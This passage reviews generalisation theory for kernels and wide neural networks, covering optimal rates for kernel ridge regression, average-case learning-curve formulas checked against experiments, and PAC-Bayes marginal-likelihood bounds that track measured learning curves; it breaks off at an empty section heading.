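With noisy labels, a faster rate than 1/√N requires information about the kernel's eigenvalues. *Optimal Rates for the Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (Caponnetto and De Vito, 2006) gives the best possible rate for kernel regression with a ridge penalty. We can derive this rate from the modes, using the same large-N approximation as before.

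With a ridge ρ, the regression learns a share λₖ/(λₖ + ρ) of mode k. The part it misses adds at most ρ/4 times the target's squared norm to the squared error. The noise adds about σ²/N for every mode learned, and the number of modes learned is approximately

Σ λₖ/(λₖ + ρ),

which is called the effective dimension. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−b), this number grows as ρ^(−1/b). The two contributions are then of order ρ and ρ^(−1/b)/N. They balance when ρ = N^(−b/(b+1)), and the squared error falls at the same rate.

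For example, suppose the kernel has eigenvalues λₖ = k^(−2), the target has a squared norm of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. At N = 10,000, the best ridge penalty is about 0.0018, the kernel learns about 36 modes, and the squared error is at most 0.0014 above the noise level. At N = 1,000,000, this bound falls to 0.00006.

A smoother target has less weight in the modes that the regression misses. Caponnetto and De Vito describe this with a number c between 1 and 2, for which the sum of gₖ²/λₖ^c has to be finite, where gₖ is the target's coefficient in mode k. At c = 1 this sum is the squared norm. The missed part then contributes ρ^c, and the squared error above the noise falls as

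N^(−bc/(bc+1)).

The exponent is always between 1/2 and 1. Values of c above 2 do not improve the rate, because the ridge shrinks even the largest mode slightly, which leaves an error of order ρ².

Caponnetto and De Vito also proved a lower bound showing that, for any learning algorithm and any N, some distribution satisfying the same assumptions has an error of at least this order. That distribution can change with N, whereas a learning curve follows a single distribution, so they proved a second lower bound for a fixed distribution. Sutherland (2017), in *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)*, corrected a mistake in their bound on the effective dimension and showed that the main theorem remains true.

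For the power laws used earlier, with squared target coefficients of k^(−a), the largest possible c is just under (a − 1)/b. The exponent then becomes (a − 1)/a, the noisy-label exponent of Cui and colleagues in different notation. This formula also holds for many targets with an infinite norm, for which c is below 1.

### The ReLU kernel on a sphere

Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, derived the rate for the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. The polynomial modes of degree l have eigenvalues of order l^(−d), and there are about l^(d−1) modes up to that degree. The k-th eigenvalue is therefore of order k^(−d/(d−1)), so b = d/(d − 1). For a target with a finite norm, the squared error falls as N^(−d/(2d−1)).

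| Dimension d | b | Exponent, finite norm (c = 1) | Exponent, smoothest targets (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.526 | 0.690 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.505 | 0.671 |

In high dimension, 1/√N is nearly the best possible worst-case rate for squared error when the labels are noisy and all we know about the target is a bound on its norm. The corresponding rate for the root of the squared error is about N^(−0.25).

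A measured squared error that falls faster than this comes from an easier target or from noiseless labels. Cohen and colleagues studied a mixture of linear and quadratic modes, which is an easier target and has noiseless labels, and the squared error fell with an exponent of 0.67 to 0.77. Slower curves, such as those of kernels on photographs, are possible because class labels need not have a finite norm.

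At ordinary sample sizes, between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the local slope of a learning curve can be far above or below 0.505. All modes of the same degree share one eigenvalue. For the four-layer network in 50 dimensions, the eigenvalue drops by a factor of about 1,200 from linear to quadratic modes and by about 37 from quadratic to cubic. A curve over this range of sample sizes covers only one or two of these drops.

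### Networks that reach the kernel's rate

Nitanda and Suzuki proved that a trained two-layer network can reach the optimal rate. They train it with stochastic gradient descent, penalise distance from the starting weights, and average the weights over one pass. The activation must be smooth, so they replace the ReLU with a close approximation. Their proof doesn't need a positive smallest eigenvalue, but the width it requires grows exponentially with N.

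They tested the theory with inputs on a circle and three targets, one built from the modes of the output layer's kernel, one from those of the input layer's kernel, and one from those of the sum of the two kernels. They trained each layer alone and both together, ten times each. Test error fell faster when they trained the layer that matched the target, or both layers, than when they trained only the wrong layer. This confirms that the match between target and kernel matters, but they did not compare the slopes of the error curves with the predicted exponents.

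Later theorems weaken the assumptions. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (Yang and Li, 2024) covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with early stopping. The target must have a finite norm and the noise must have light tails, but the inputs can follow any bounded distribution that has a density. The rate is the square of the kernel's critical radius, which is roughly the error level at which the noise picked up in the learned modes equals the size of what remains to be learned. For inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the rate is N^(−d/(2d−1)) for a network without biases and N^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)) for one with biases. The paper calls the second rate slightly sharper, but it is slower because its exponent is smaller (0.556 against 0.571 at d = 4).

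*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a single fully connected network of any depth. The inputs must lie on the unit sphere and the labels between −1 and 1. The activation must be bounded and have bounded first and second derivatives, which allows tanh but not the ReLU. Training updates only the hidden layers, from a symmetric initialisation that makes the initial output 0.

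The proof shows that the squared distance between the network and its infinite-width kernel predictor is at most of order t⁴/m, where m is the width and t is the step size times the number of steps. For a target with a finite norm in high dimension, gradient descent should stop when t is about √N. The bound is then of order N²/m, and keeping it below 1/√N requires a width of about N^2.5, or 10¹⁰ neurons per layer at N = 10,000. This estimate omits a factor of d and another that grows exponentially with depth. The width is still far less than the N⁷ or N⁸ in the older theorems.

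Zhou and colleagues also allow targets with an infinite norm, provided that c + 1/b is greater than 1. Under the power laws above, a must therefore be greater than b, which is also the condition for Q/N to fall as N grows. The Laplace kernel meets this condition on MNIST. Wei and colleagues measured b above a in all six of their image experiments, so a theorem with this condition would not cover those experiments. Zhou and colleagues list only theorems as their contributions, so the predicted slope still needs a test on trained deep networks.

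El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, applied early-stopping bounds for two-layer ReLU networks to problems in which one regression depends on the solution of another. To make the bounds hold on average over training sets, they set the network's output to 0 in the rare cases where it might leave the kernel regime. Experiments on synthetic data illustrate the results. In further experiments outside the kernel regime, feature learning improved performance.

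### Errors at every input, and networks that fit the noise

The rates above are for the average error over the input distribution. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, instead bounded the error at the worst input on the sphere. Their bound requires the target to have a finite norm and the training inputs to be spread almost evenly. They spread the inputs by choosing each new one where the model is most uncertain.

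Vakili and colleagues' bound is about √(G/N), where G is the information gain, a measure of how much can be learned about the function from N noisy labels. For the ReLU tangent kernel, G grows as N^((d−1)/d), so the worst error falls as N^(−1/(2d)). Halving the error takes 64 times as much data in 3 dimensions and 2¹⁰⁰ times as much in 50. Smoother activations give faster rates, but for a smaller set of target functions. In three dimensions, squaring the ReLU improves the rate from N^(−0.17) to N^(−0.30). Vakili and colleagues also measured error rates on synthetic functions that meet the assumptions and found them consistent with the predictions. This is the most direct test of a rate in N for any theorem in this section.

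*On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (Ju, Lin and Shroff, 2021) studies the linearised two-layer ReLU network that fits its labels exactly, including any noise. The target functions are weighted averages of the kernel, f(x) = ∫K(x, z)g(z)dz, with a bounded weight function g. For an infinitely wide network without noise, the absolute error at almost every input is at most N^(−(1−1/q)/2), for any q ≥ 1.

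A large q brings the rate close to 1/√N, but the guarantee then needs more examples to take effect. If g is at most 1 in absolute value, the main part of the failure probability drops below 5 per cent at about 2,100 examples for q = 2, where the rate is N^(−0.25), and at about 4.3 million for q = 4, where it is N^(−0.375). For 50 examples on a circle, the theorem requires about 100 million neurons. The noise term in the bound grows with N, so the bound is useful only for nearly noiseless labels.

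Ju and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the error does not vanish at any N or width for targets outside a slightly larger class, in which g may include isolated spikes. This agrees with the earlier finding that a ReLU network without biases cannot learn odd powers above 1. In simulations with 50 examples on a circle, the error on a learnable target kept falling as the width grew, and a trained network behaved similarly over a wide range of widths. On a target made of the odd frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, the linearised network always did worse than predicting 0. These simulations vary the width at a fixed N, so they do not test the rate in N.

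### Networks whose features change

Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption of a fixed kernel, but neither proves a faster rate in N. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap between test and training loss, up to constants and logarithms, by

√( (1/N) · Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) · rₗ ),

where dₗ is the width of layer l and rₗ is the effective dimension of the features that enter it. The bound falls faster than 1/√N only if the features become simpler as N grows.

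The bound still depends directly on the layer widths. For five layers of 1,000 neurons, each receiving features of effective dimension 10, the sum is 100,000. At N = 50,000 the bound is 1.4 even if the constant is 1. The general theorem also measures the features partly on the unknown input distribution. A version that uses only the training set needs a further condition, and Li and Xu leave open when it holds.

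In the experiments, training reduced the effective rank of the features, and larger networks had lower complexity. On CIFAR-10, most layers of a residual network compressed to an effective rank near 0. These results support the claim that larger networks can have smaller bounds, but they concern network size and training time, not the slope of a learning curve.

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) follow the tangent kernel as it changes during training. They divide the possible changes to the training outputs into a signal channel, where training reduces the loss, and a reservoir, where it does not. Errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. In the exact version of this result, the reservoir is empty whenever the kernel matrix stays positive definite, as the two-layer theorem assumes at the start of training. In practice, the argument therefore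 relies on eigenvalues close to 0.

For squared error, Litman and Guo prove that the change in the test outputs over a training run is a fixed matrix times the change in the training outputs. They tested this on a network whose kernel moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. The matrix depends on the kernel between training and test inputs throughout training, so it describes a finished run and does not predict the test error at a larger N. They also estimate that, after training time T, directions that contain only noise move the test outputs by order T/√N, plus a term for the randomness of the batches, while real signal moves them by order T. This estimate requires the gradients to be stable when individual training examples change.

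## Predicting the learning curve instead of bounding it

Average-case theory estimates the squared error for one target, averaged over random training sets. Unlike a bound, the estimate has no guarantee and can be too high or too low, but for kernel regression it often lies very close to the measured curve.

### The formula

The calculation uses the eigenvalue λₖ of each mode k, the target's coefficient gₖ in that mode, the variance σ² of the label noise and the ridge ρ, which is 0 for a network trained to convergence. The first step is to find the number κ that solves

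N = Σ λₖ/(λₖ + κ) + Nρ/κ.

The kernel then learns the share Lₖ = λₖ/(λₖ + κ) of mode k, and the expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

N/(N − Σ Lₖ²) · (Σ (1 − Lₖ)² gₖ² + σ²).

As N grows, κ shrinks and the kernel learns more modes. The term in brackets is the error of the average fitted function, and the factor in front accounts for how much individual fits vary around that average. This factor multiplies both the noise and the unlearned part of the target, so the unlearned part behaves like extra noise.

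The earlier share λ/(λ + σ²/N) is a rougher version of this formula. For the target on the 50-dimensional sphere, the full formula gives an error of 0.38 at N = 1,000 and 0.17 at N = 3,500, close to the 0.37 and 0.16 from the corrected theory of Cohen and colleagues.

Without a ridge, the equation for κ makes the shares add up to N. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, proved that this is exact for any training set with an invertible kernel matrix. Take each mode φₖ in turn as the target, and let φₖ(X) be the list of its values at the training inputs. The fitted function is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹φₖ(X), and the share is the average of its product with φₖ(x) over all inputs. By the definition of a mode, the average of φₖ(x)k(x) is λₖφₖ(X), so the share is

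λₖ φₖ(X)ᵀK⁻¹φₖ(X).

The matrices λₖφₖ(X)φₖ(X)ᵀ sum to K, so the shares sum to the trace of K⁻¹K, which is N. A kernel can therefore learn one mode faster only by learning others more slowly.

Simon and colleagues used this to show that some targets cannot be learned from a practical number of examples. Suppose each input is a string of d bits, with d odd, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For a fully connected network's kernel, this target has the smallest eigenvalue in a group of 2^(d−1) modes. Its share is then at most N/2^(d−1), and its error is at least (1 − N/2^(d−1))². With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 0.82, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

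### A case to check by hand

Suppose the kernel has M modes with the same eigenvalue, the target's mean square is 1, and there is no noise or ridge. If N is below M, the shares are equal and add up to N, so each is N/M. The bracket is (1 − N/M)² and the factor is 1/(1 − N/M), so the error is

1 − N/M.

The same answer follows from geometry for linear regression on Gaussian inputs in M dimensions. The fitted weight vector is the projection of the true weight vector onto the N-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. The inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the projection keeps a fraction N/M of its squared length on average.

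Noise greatly changes the learning curve. The table gives the formula's error for M = 800, measured against the noiseless target. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) showed in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* that, in this case, the best ridge adds exactly σ² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix if K(x,x) averages 1.

| N | No noise | σ² = 0.1, no ridge | σ² = 0.1, best ridge |
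|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 720 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 760 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With 800-dimensional inputs and no ridge, the error grows without limit as N approaches 800 and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Canatar and colleagues simulated this case with Gaussian inputs, and the averages over 15 trials matched the formula.

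Training on a few examples can also give a larger error than training on none, even without noise. According to Simon and colleagues, the error on a mode at first rises with the number of examples if the mode's eigenvalue is below Σλⱼ²/(2Σλⱼ). For the kernel on the 50-dimensional sphere, this threshold is 1.4, and every mode except the constant is below it. With only a few examples, kernel regression fits these modes as if they were constant.

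### Predicted and measured curves

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, first tested the formula on spheres, where the modes are known polynomials. They used the tangent kernel of a four-layer ReLU network and averaged over 50 trials. The error in each group of modes began to fall when N reached roughly the number of modes in the group, as the formula predicted.

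They then trained finite networks on targets made of polynomials of a single degree. In 30 dimensions, two-layer networks with 10,000 hidden neurons followed the predicted curves. So did four-layer networks with 500 neurons per hidden layer. These needed more than about 200 examples to learn a quadratic target and did not learn a degree-4 target at any N tested.

For images, the modes have to be estimated from data, usually by computing the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix of a large labelled sample, for example 10,000 images. The eigenvalues divided by 10,000 approximate λₖ, and the projections of the labels onto the eigenvectors give gₖ. The formula then predicts the average error over all 10,000 images, including the N training images, on which the error is 0. To get the average error on the other images, Simon and colleagues divide the prediction by 1 − N/10,000, which doubles it at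 N = 5,000.

Several groups found close agreement on images:

- Bordelon and colleagues used 8,000 handwritten digits and the tangent kernel of a three-layer network. The measured errors of both the kernel and the trained network matched the prediction.
- Canatar and colleagues used a two-layer tangent kernel to separate 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s, with 50 trials. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s, because more of that target lies in the top modes.
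- They also tested a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 160 trials. With a noise variance of 0.5, the measured curves had the predicted peak.
- Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, separated 0s from 9s without a ridge, using a five-layer tangent kernel and two Gaussian kernels. They varied N from 2 to 20,000 and repeated each measurement 50 times.

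Simon and colleagues tested how well the predictions hold for finite networks. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on all kinds of parity targets over 8 bits and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran 30 trials per point for the parity targets and 15 for the image datasets. The learned shares and the squared errors matched the theory. In a separate test on the 8-bit inputs, the predictions were still informative at a width of 50. Higher learning rates tended to worsen the match.

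The formula also shows why a fixed stopping time, which acts like a fixed ridge, flattens a learning curve. Because κ cannot fall below ρ, the same modes stay unlearned however large N becomes. Simon and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and ran kernel regression on MNIST. In both cases, the error curves for different N overlapped early in training and separated later. For the kernel, they separated at about the predicted time.

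### Estimating the error from the training set

The formula requires the true eigenvalues, and Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of a sample approach them slowly. Generalised cross-validation avoids the problem by using two consequences of the theory. The first is that the training error is (ρ/κ)² times the test error, whatever the target. The second is that 1/κ is approximately the average of 1/(sᵢ + ρ), where the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/N. Together they give

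test error ≈ training error / (average of ρ/(sᵢ + ρ))².

The method dates from 1978, when Craven and Wahba derived it by adapting ordinary cross-validation. The kernel alignment risk estimator of Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, is the same quantity in another form. Written in terms of the kernel matrix and the labels, it has a limit without a ridge:

test error ≈ N · yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)².

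This estimate is computed from the same K and y as the complexity term Q = yᵀK⁻¹y. For the two inputs in the first section, with kernel value 0.6 between them, it is 0.16 for equal labels and 2.56 for opposite ones. Leaving out one example gives the same numbers. Kernel regression trained on only the first input, with label +1, predicts 0.6 at the second, so the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 if the second label is +1 and 1.6² = 2.56 if it is −1.

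For random labels of +1 and −1, the estimate averages at least 1, as it should. If all the inputs are at right angles to each other, the estimate is exactly 1 at every N, which is the true squared error of a predictor that outputs 0 on new inputs. The leading term of the two-layer bound is 2 in that case.

Jacot and colleagues compared the estimate with measured errors for three kinds of kernel, using 2,000 handwritten 7s and 9s and 1,000 examples from Higgs, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. The estimate closely matched the measured errors over a range of kernel widths and ridges. With only 200 digits, the estimate picked out the best width and ridge, as did fourfold cross-validation.

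Wei and colleagues applied generalised cross-validation to kernels taken from residual networks. Over 90 per cent of the estimates were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. The estimates also gave good slopes for the learning curves. The table shows the exponent of the squared error as a function of N, with the best ridge at each N. The last column comes from a method that uses the eigenvalues but treats the target as evenly spread over the modes. The method's two free parameters were fitted to the measured errors.

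| Network and images | Measured | Cross-validation estimate | Eigenvalues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random start | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.134 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.070 |
| Food-101, pretrained | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.035 |

Norm-based bounds, which rise with N on these tasks, get even the sign of the slope wrong.

### What is proved

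The first derivations were heuristic. Bordelon and colleagues calculated how one extra example changes the fitted function. This calculation involves the average of a ratio, which they replaced with the ratio of the averages. They then treated N as a continuous variable. A second derivation with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, gave the same result. Simon and colleagues used simpler algebra but assumed that independent Gaussian variables can replace the modes.

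Jacot and colleagues proved a theorem with explicit error terms under a similar Gaussian assumption. It requires a positive ridge, and its error terms grow with K(x,x)/(ρ√N). If K(x,x) is 1 and ρ is 0.01, this ratio is still 1 at N = 10,000. Wei and colleagues proved that generalised cross-validation is accurate to about 1/(ρ√N), assuming a standard law for random matrices. Neither theorem covers the case without a ridge, which corresponds to a fully trained network.

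Later work replaced the heuristics with deterministic equivalents, which are fixed numbers provably close to a random quantity. Cheng and Montanari showed that these match the part of the error due to the target to within a relative error of about 1/√N, and the part due to noise to within about 1/N. Misiakiewicz and Saeed point out that the proof excludes most nonlinear kernels on the sphere. It also requires Σgₖ²/λₖ² to be finite, which holds only for very smooth targets.

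Misiakiewicz and Saeed removed both restrictions. Their theorem covers any target with a finite mean square, including those with an infinite RKHS norm, and gives explicit error terms at finite N. It requires that the top modes not take extreme values too often, and that the remaining modes add almost the same constant to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. The same effect acted as label noise in the 50-dimensional example. They verified these conditions for dot-product kernels on the sphere, and also proved that generalised cross-validation is accurate over a range of ridges that includes 0.

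*The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Zhong, 2022) analyses a linearised two-layer network of m neurons with inputs on a sphere in d dimensions. Its test error is close to that of the infinitely wide kernel once the number of weights, m·d, exceeds N by a factor of some power of a logarithm. With 10,000 examples in 500 dimensions, 20 neurons have as many weights as there are examples, whereas the two-layer bound required about 10³² neurons. The result does not establish whether a trained network of this width stays close to its linearisation.

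In simulations in 20 dimensions, the test error was large when the number of weights was about N, and fell quickly to the kernel's value as the width grew.

Takhanov and Assylbekov (2026), in *Conditional KRR*, extended the predictions to kernel regression with some unpenalised features. They proved that, for a fixed ridge, these features add a squared error of at most order 1/√N. In small experiments, the added error usually fell as about 1/N.

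### Where the predictions fail

The Gaussian assumption can fail badly. Suppose there are M equally common inputs, and the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. All M eigenvalues are equal, so the formula gives an error of 1 − N/M. But independent draws repeat some inputs and miss others. The predictor is right on the inputs it has seen and outputs 0 on the rest, so the true error is about e^(−N/M). At N = M the formula gives 0, but the true error is about 0.37. If the N inputs are all different, the formula is exact.

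This kernel is artificial. Simon and colleagues report that the assumption is generally accurate in practice, but cite work showing that it does not quite hold in some noisy, low-dimensional settings.

The errors of finite networks can also deviate from the predicted curve at large N. Canatar and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 50,000 hidden neurons on a linear target in 25 dimensions. The errors matched the theory up to a certain N and then departed from it, which they attribute to the finite width. If a network's kernel changes during training, as in the networks trained on dogs and horses, its learning curve can have a different exponent even at small N.

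*A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) lists two more limits. The theory covers only squared error, and the eigenvalues of tangent kernels are known only in the simplest cases. With labels of +1 and −1, the predicted squared error is still an upper bound on the average fraction of mistakes, though often a loose one.

The predictions for images are also not forecasts from small samples, since Misiakiewicz and Saeed needed 25,000 images to predict the error for training sets of up to 20,000. Generalised cross-validation needs just the training set, but it estimates the error only at the current N. Extending the curve to larger N requires a further assumption, such as the power laws that Wei and colleagues fitted to the eigenvalues and the target.

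## A PAC-Bayes bound that tracks measured curves

Average-case predictions follow measured curves closely but come with no guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are guaranteed, and at least one of them falls at about the same rate as the measured error. These bounds are larger for predictors that were less probable under a prior, a probability distribution over functions that the theorist fixes before training.

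### Charging for improbable functions

Take a list of classifiers and a prior that gives classifier h the probability P(h). A classifier with error ε gets N independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Now allow each classifier a chance of δP(h) of fitting the data by luck. These chances add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that makes no training errors satisfies

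ε ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

If the prior gives G classifiers equal probability, ln(1/P(h)) is ln G, the term from the finite-class bound in the first section. If the prior is unequal, the bound is tighter for classifiers with higher prior probability. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 per cent for a classifier with prior probability 1/1,000 and 23 per cent for one with prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound has N in the denominator instead of √N because it covers only classifiers with zero training error.

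PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a classifier that the algorithm draws at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The complexity term becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the prior P, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a rate of 1/√N for an early PAC-Bayes bound, which David McAllester proved in 1999 for losses between 0 and 1. This rate holds when the KL divergence stays fixed, but for networks the divergence can grow with N.

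### The marginal-likelihood bound

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses as its prior the distribution of functions computed by a network with random weights. The posterior Q is the same distribution restricted to functions that label every training example correctly. Let p be the marginal likelihood, the probability that a random network labels every training example correctly. The restriction multiplies the probability of each remaining function by 1/p, so the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/p).

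The theorem covers two-class problems in which the inputs determine the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and at least 1 − γ over the draw from Q, the error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/p) + ln N + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (N − 1).

A simplified proof gives nearly the same inequality. For an error level ε fixed in advance, a function with higher error fits the training set with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Averaged over training sets, the fraction of random networks that have error above ε and still fit is therefore at most (1 − ε)^N. By Markov's inequality, this fraction is at most (1 − ε)^N/δ with probability 1 − δ. Networks with error above ε then make up at most (1 − ε)^N/(δp) of those that fit. Setting this bound equal to γ gives the inequality with N in place of N − 1 and without ln N. The full theorem has N − 1 and the ln N term because p, and so the resulting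 ε, depends on the training set.

To estimate p, Valle-Pérez and Louis use the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network are jointly Gaussian, which makes the network a Gaussian process. The covariance between two outputs is a kernel computed from the outputs themselves, whereas the tangent kernel is computed from their gradients. Then p is the probability that a Gaussian vector with this covariance has the correct sign at all N training inputs. For two inputs with variance 1 and covariance 0.6, p is 0.35 if the labels are equal and 0.15 if they are opposite, so ln(1/p) is 1.0 or 1.9.

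Random labels are a useful check on the bound. The prior probabilities P of the 2^N possible labellings of the training inputs add up to 1, so the average of ln(1/P) over random labels is at least N·ln 2. This makes the bound about 0.5 or more, where 0.5 is the error of guessing. If the prior gives every labelling the same probability, the bound at N = 10,000 is 0.501. For random labels, the leading term of the two-layer kernel bound is at least 2 on average.

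### Why the slope can match the data

If a function drawn from Q after N examples mislabels the next input with probability e, then adding that example multiplies p by 1 − e. This raises −ln p by −ln(1 − e), which is close to e when e is small. The total −ln p is therefore roughly the sum of the errors along the learning curve.

If the average error is bN^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, this sum grows as bN^(1−α)/(1 − α). Dividing by N gives a bound of bN^(−α)/(1 − α), which has the same slope as the error and is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α). The table uses b = 0.6, α = 0.3 and δ = γ = 0.05.

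| N | Error | Charge ln(1/p) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 108 | 11.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.8% | 541 | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% | 2,710 | 2.7% |

As N grows 100-fold, the bound's complexity term grows only 25-fold. Over the same range, the ratio of bound to error falls from 1.51 to 1.42, close to the predicted 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a version of this result for large N. They assume that the average error follows a power law with α between 0 and 1, and that e never exceeds a fixed number below 1. The charge then grows as N^(1−α), and the bound falls at the same rate as the error. They call the bound optimal up to a constant because an upper bound cannot lie below the error on average.

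The constant equals 1/(1 − α) only if the variance of e becomes small compared with its mean. Otherwise, confident mistakes can make it larger, because a new example that the fitted functions mislabel with probability 0.99 adds 4.6 to the charge but only 0.99 to the sum of errors.

The theorem assumes the power law without explaining it. It also excludes errors that fall faster than 1/N. The sum of such errors stays finite, so the bound falls only as (ln N)/N and its ratio to the error grows. Errors would fall this fast for the smoothest noiseless targets in the earlier sections, but the measured exponents for classification error on images are well below 1.

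### Nineteen architectures and five datasets

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures ranging from fully connected networks to large residual ones. The five image datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They turned each dataset into a two-class task by separating the first half of the classes from the second, and trained each network to zero training error using Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that adapts its step sizes. Most data points are averages over eight random starts and training samples.

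The bound's learning curves had about the same slopes as the measured ones, with a vertical offset that depended on the architecture. For a fully connected network on EMNIST, the bound reproduced a sudden drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 examples. For other architectures it matched only the overall trend.

Two estimates of the bound's exponent both correlated well with the measured exponents, which clustered by dataset. The first was the slope of a straight line fitted to the bound on a log–log plot. The second was α = 1 − 1/C, where C is the ratio of the bound to the measured error, so a ratio of 1.43 gives an exponent of 0.3. Fully connected networks on MNIST and KMNIST were outliers in both the measured exponents and those estimated from the bound.

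However, the line-fitted exponents differed from the measured ones in absolute value, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attributed to the numerical approximation of p. On CIFAR-10, the measured curve was not a clean power law at batch size 32, though it was cleaner at 256. The evidence therefore supports the ranking of slopes across datasets more strongly than the value of any one slope.

In other tests they kept N fixed. With 10,000 examples, the bound rose as they corrupted more labels, and it ranked the three datasets correctly. On 1,000 KMNIST images, it correctly ranked average pooling ahead of max pooling, and both ahead of no pooling. Pooling layers merge the responses of neighbouring positions in an image. With 15,000 examples, the bound correlated with the test error across the larger architectures, but the correlation disappeared when N was too small.

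### The seven requirements

Valle-Pérez and Louis judge every family of bounds, including their own, by seven requirements.

| Requirement | Their verdict on this bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the difficulty of the data | met | correct order of datasets and of label corruption |
| Follows the training-set size | met | similar slopes on all five datasets |
| Follows the architecture | met | correlation at fixed N |
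| Follows the optimiser | out of scope | p does not depend on how training proceeds |
| Is close to the true error | met | values well below guessing on most tasks |
| Is cheap to compute | unsettled | cost grows as N³, which limits N to about 100,000 |
| Is rigorous | unsettled | proved for random sampling, not for SGD |

This bound automatically meets the part of the fifth requirement that rules out vacuous bounds, because the logarithm on the left of the inequality keeps ε below 1 for any p. On a two-class task, a better test is whether the bound is below 0.5 and close to the measured error.

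They left open how bounds based on the tangent kernel depend on N, because they knew of no study that had measured it. Wei and colleagues later measured √(Q/N) and found that it rises with N.

Valle-Pérez and Louis describe two earlier large-scale comparisons of generalisation measures. Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures, mostly while varying training settings, and scored them by average performance. The best was a measure of sharpness, or how much the loss rises under the worst small change to the weights. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) also varied the dataset and N. They showed that a measure with a good average can fail badly under particular changes, and argued that measures should not be judged by averages alone.

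### Functions instead of weights

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for networks define the prior and Q as distributions over weights, typically Gaussian. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that the KL divergence between the resulting distributions over functions is never larger than the KL divergence between the distributions over weights.

The difference can be very large, because many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,024 neurons has 1,024! orderings, and ln(1,024!) is about 6,080. A Q that covers only one of these orderings can therefore have a KL divergence up to 6,080 larger than a Q that covers them all. At N = 10,000, an increase of 6,080 would add 0.61 to the right-hand side of the inequality, which is enough on its own to give a bound of 46 per cent.

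Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, compared the two kinds of bound on a 50-layer residual network. A standard bound on the weights was almost the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the errors and their slopes differed. The marginal-likelihood bound was close to the error on two-class versions of all three datasets, put them in the same order as their errors, and reproduced the trend in their slopes.

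They also examined the tightest published PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a compressed copy of the network. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the KL divergence hardly changed with N. Most of the bound's value came from the training error of the compressed copy, which was large and grew with N. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) likewise concludes that leading PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have limited connections to generalisation and the marginal likelihood.

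### Approximating the probability

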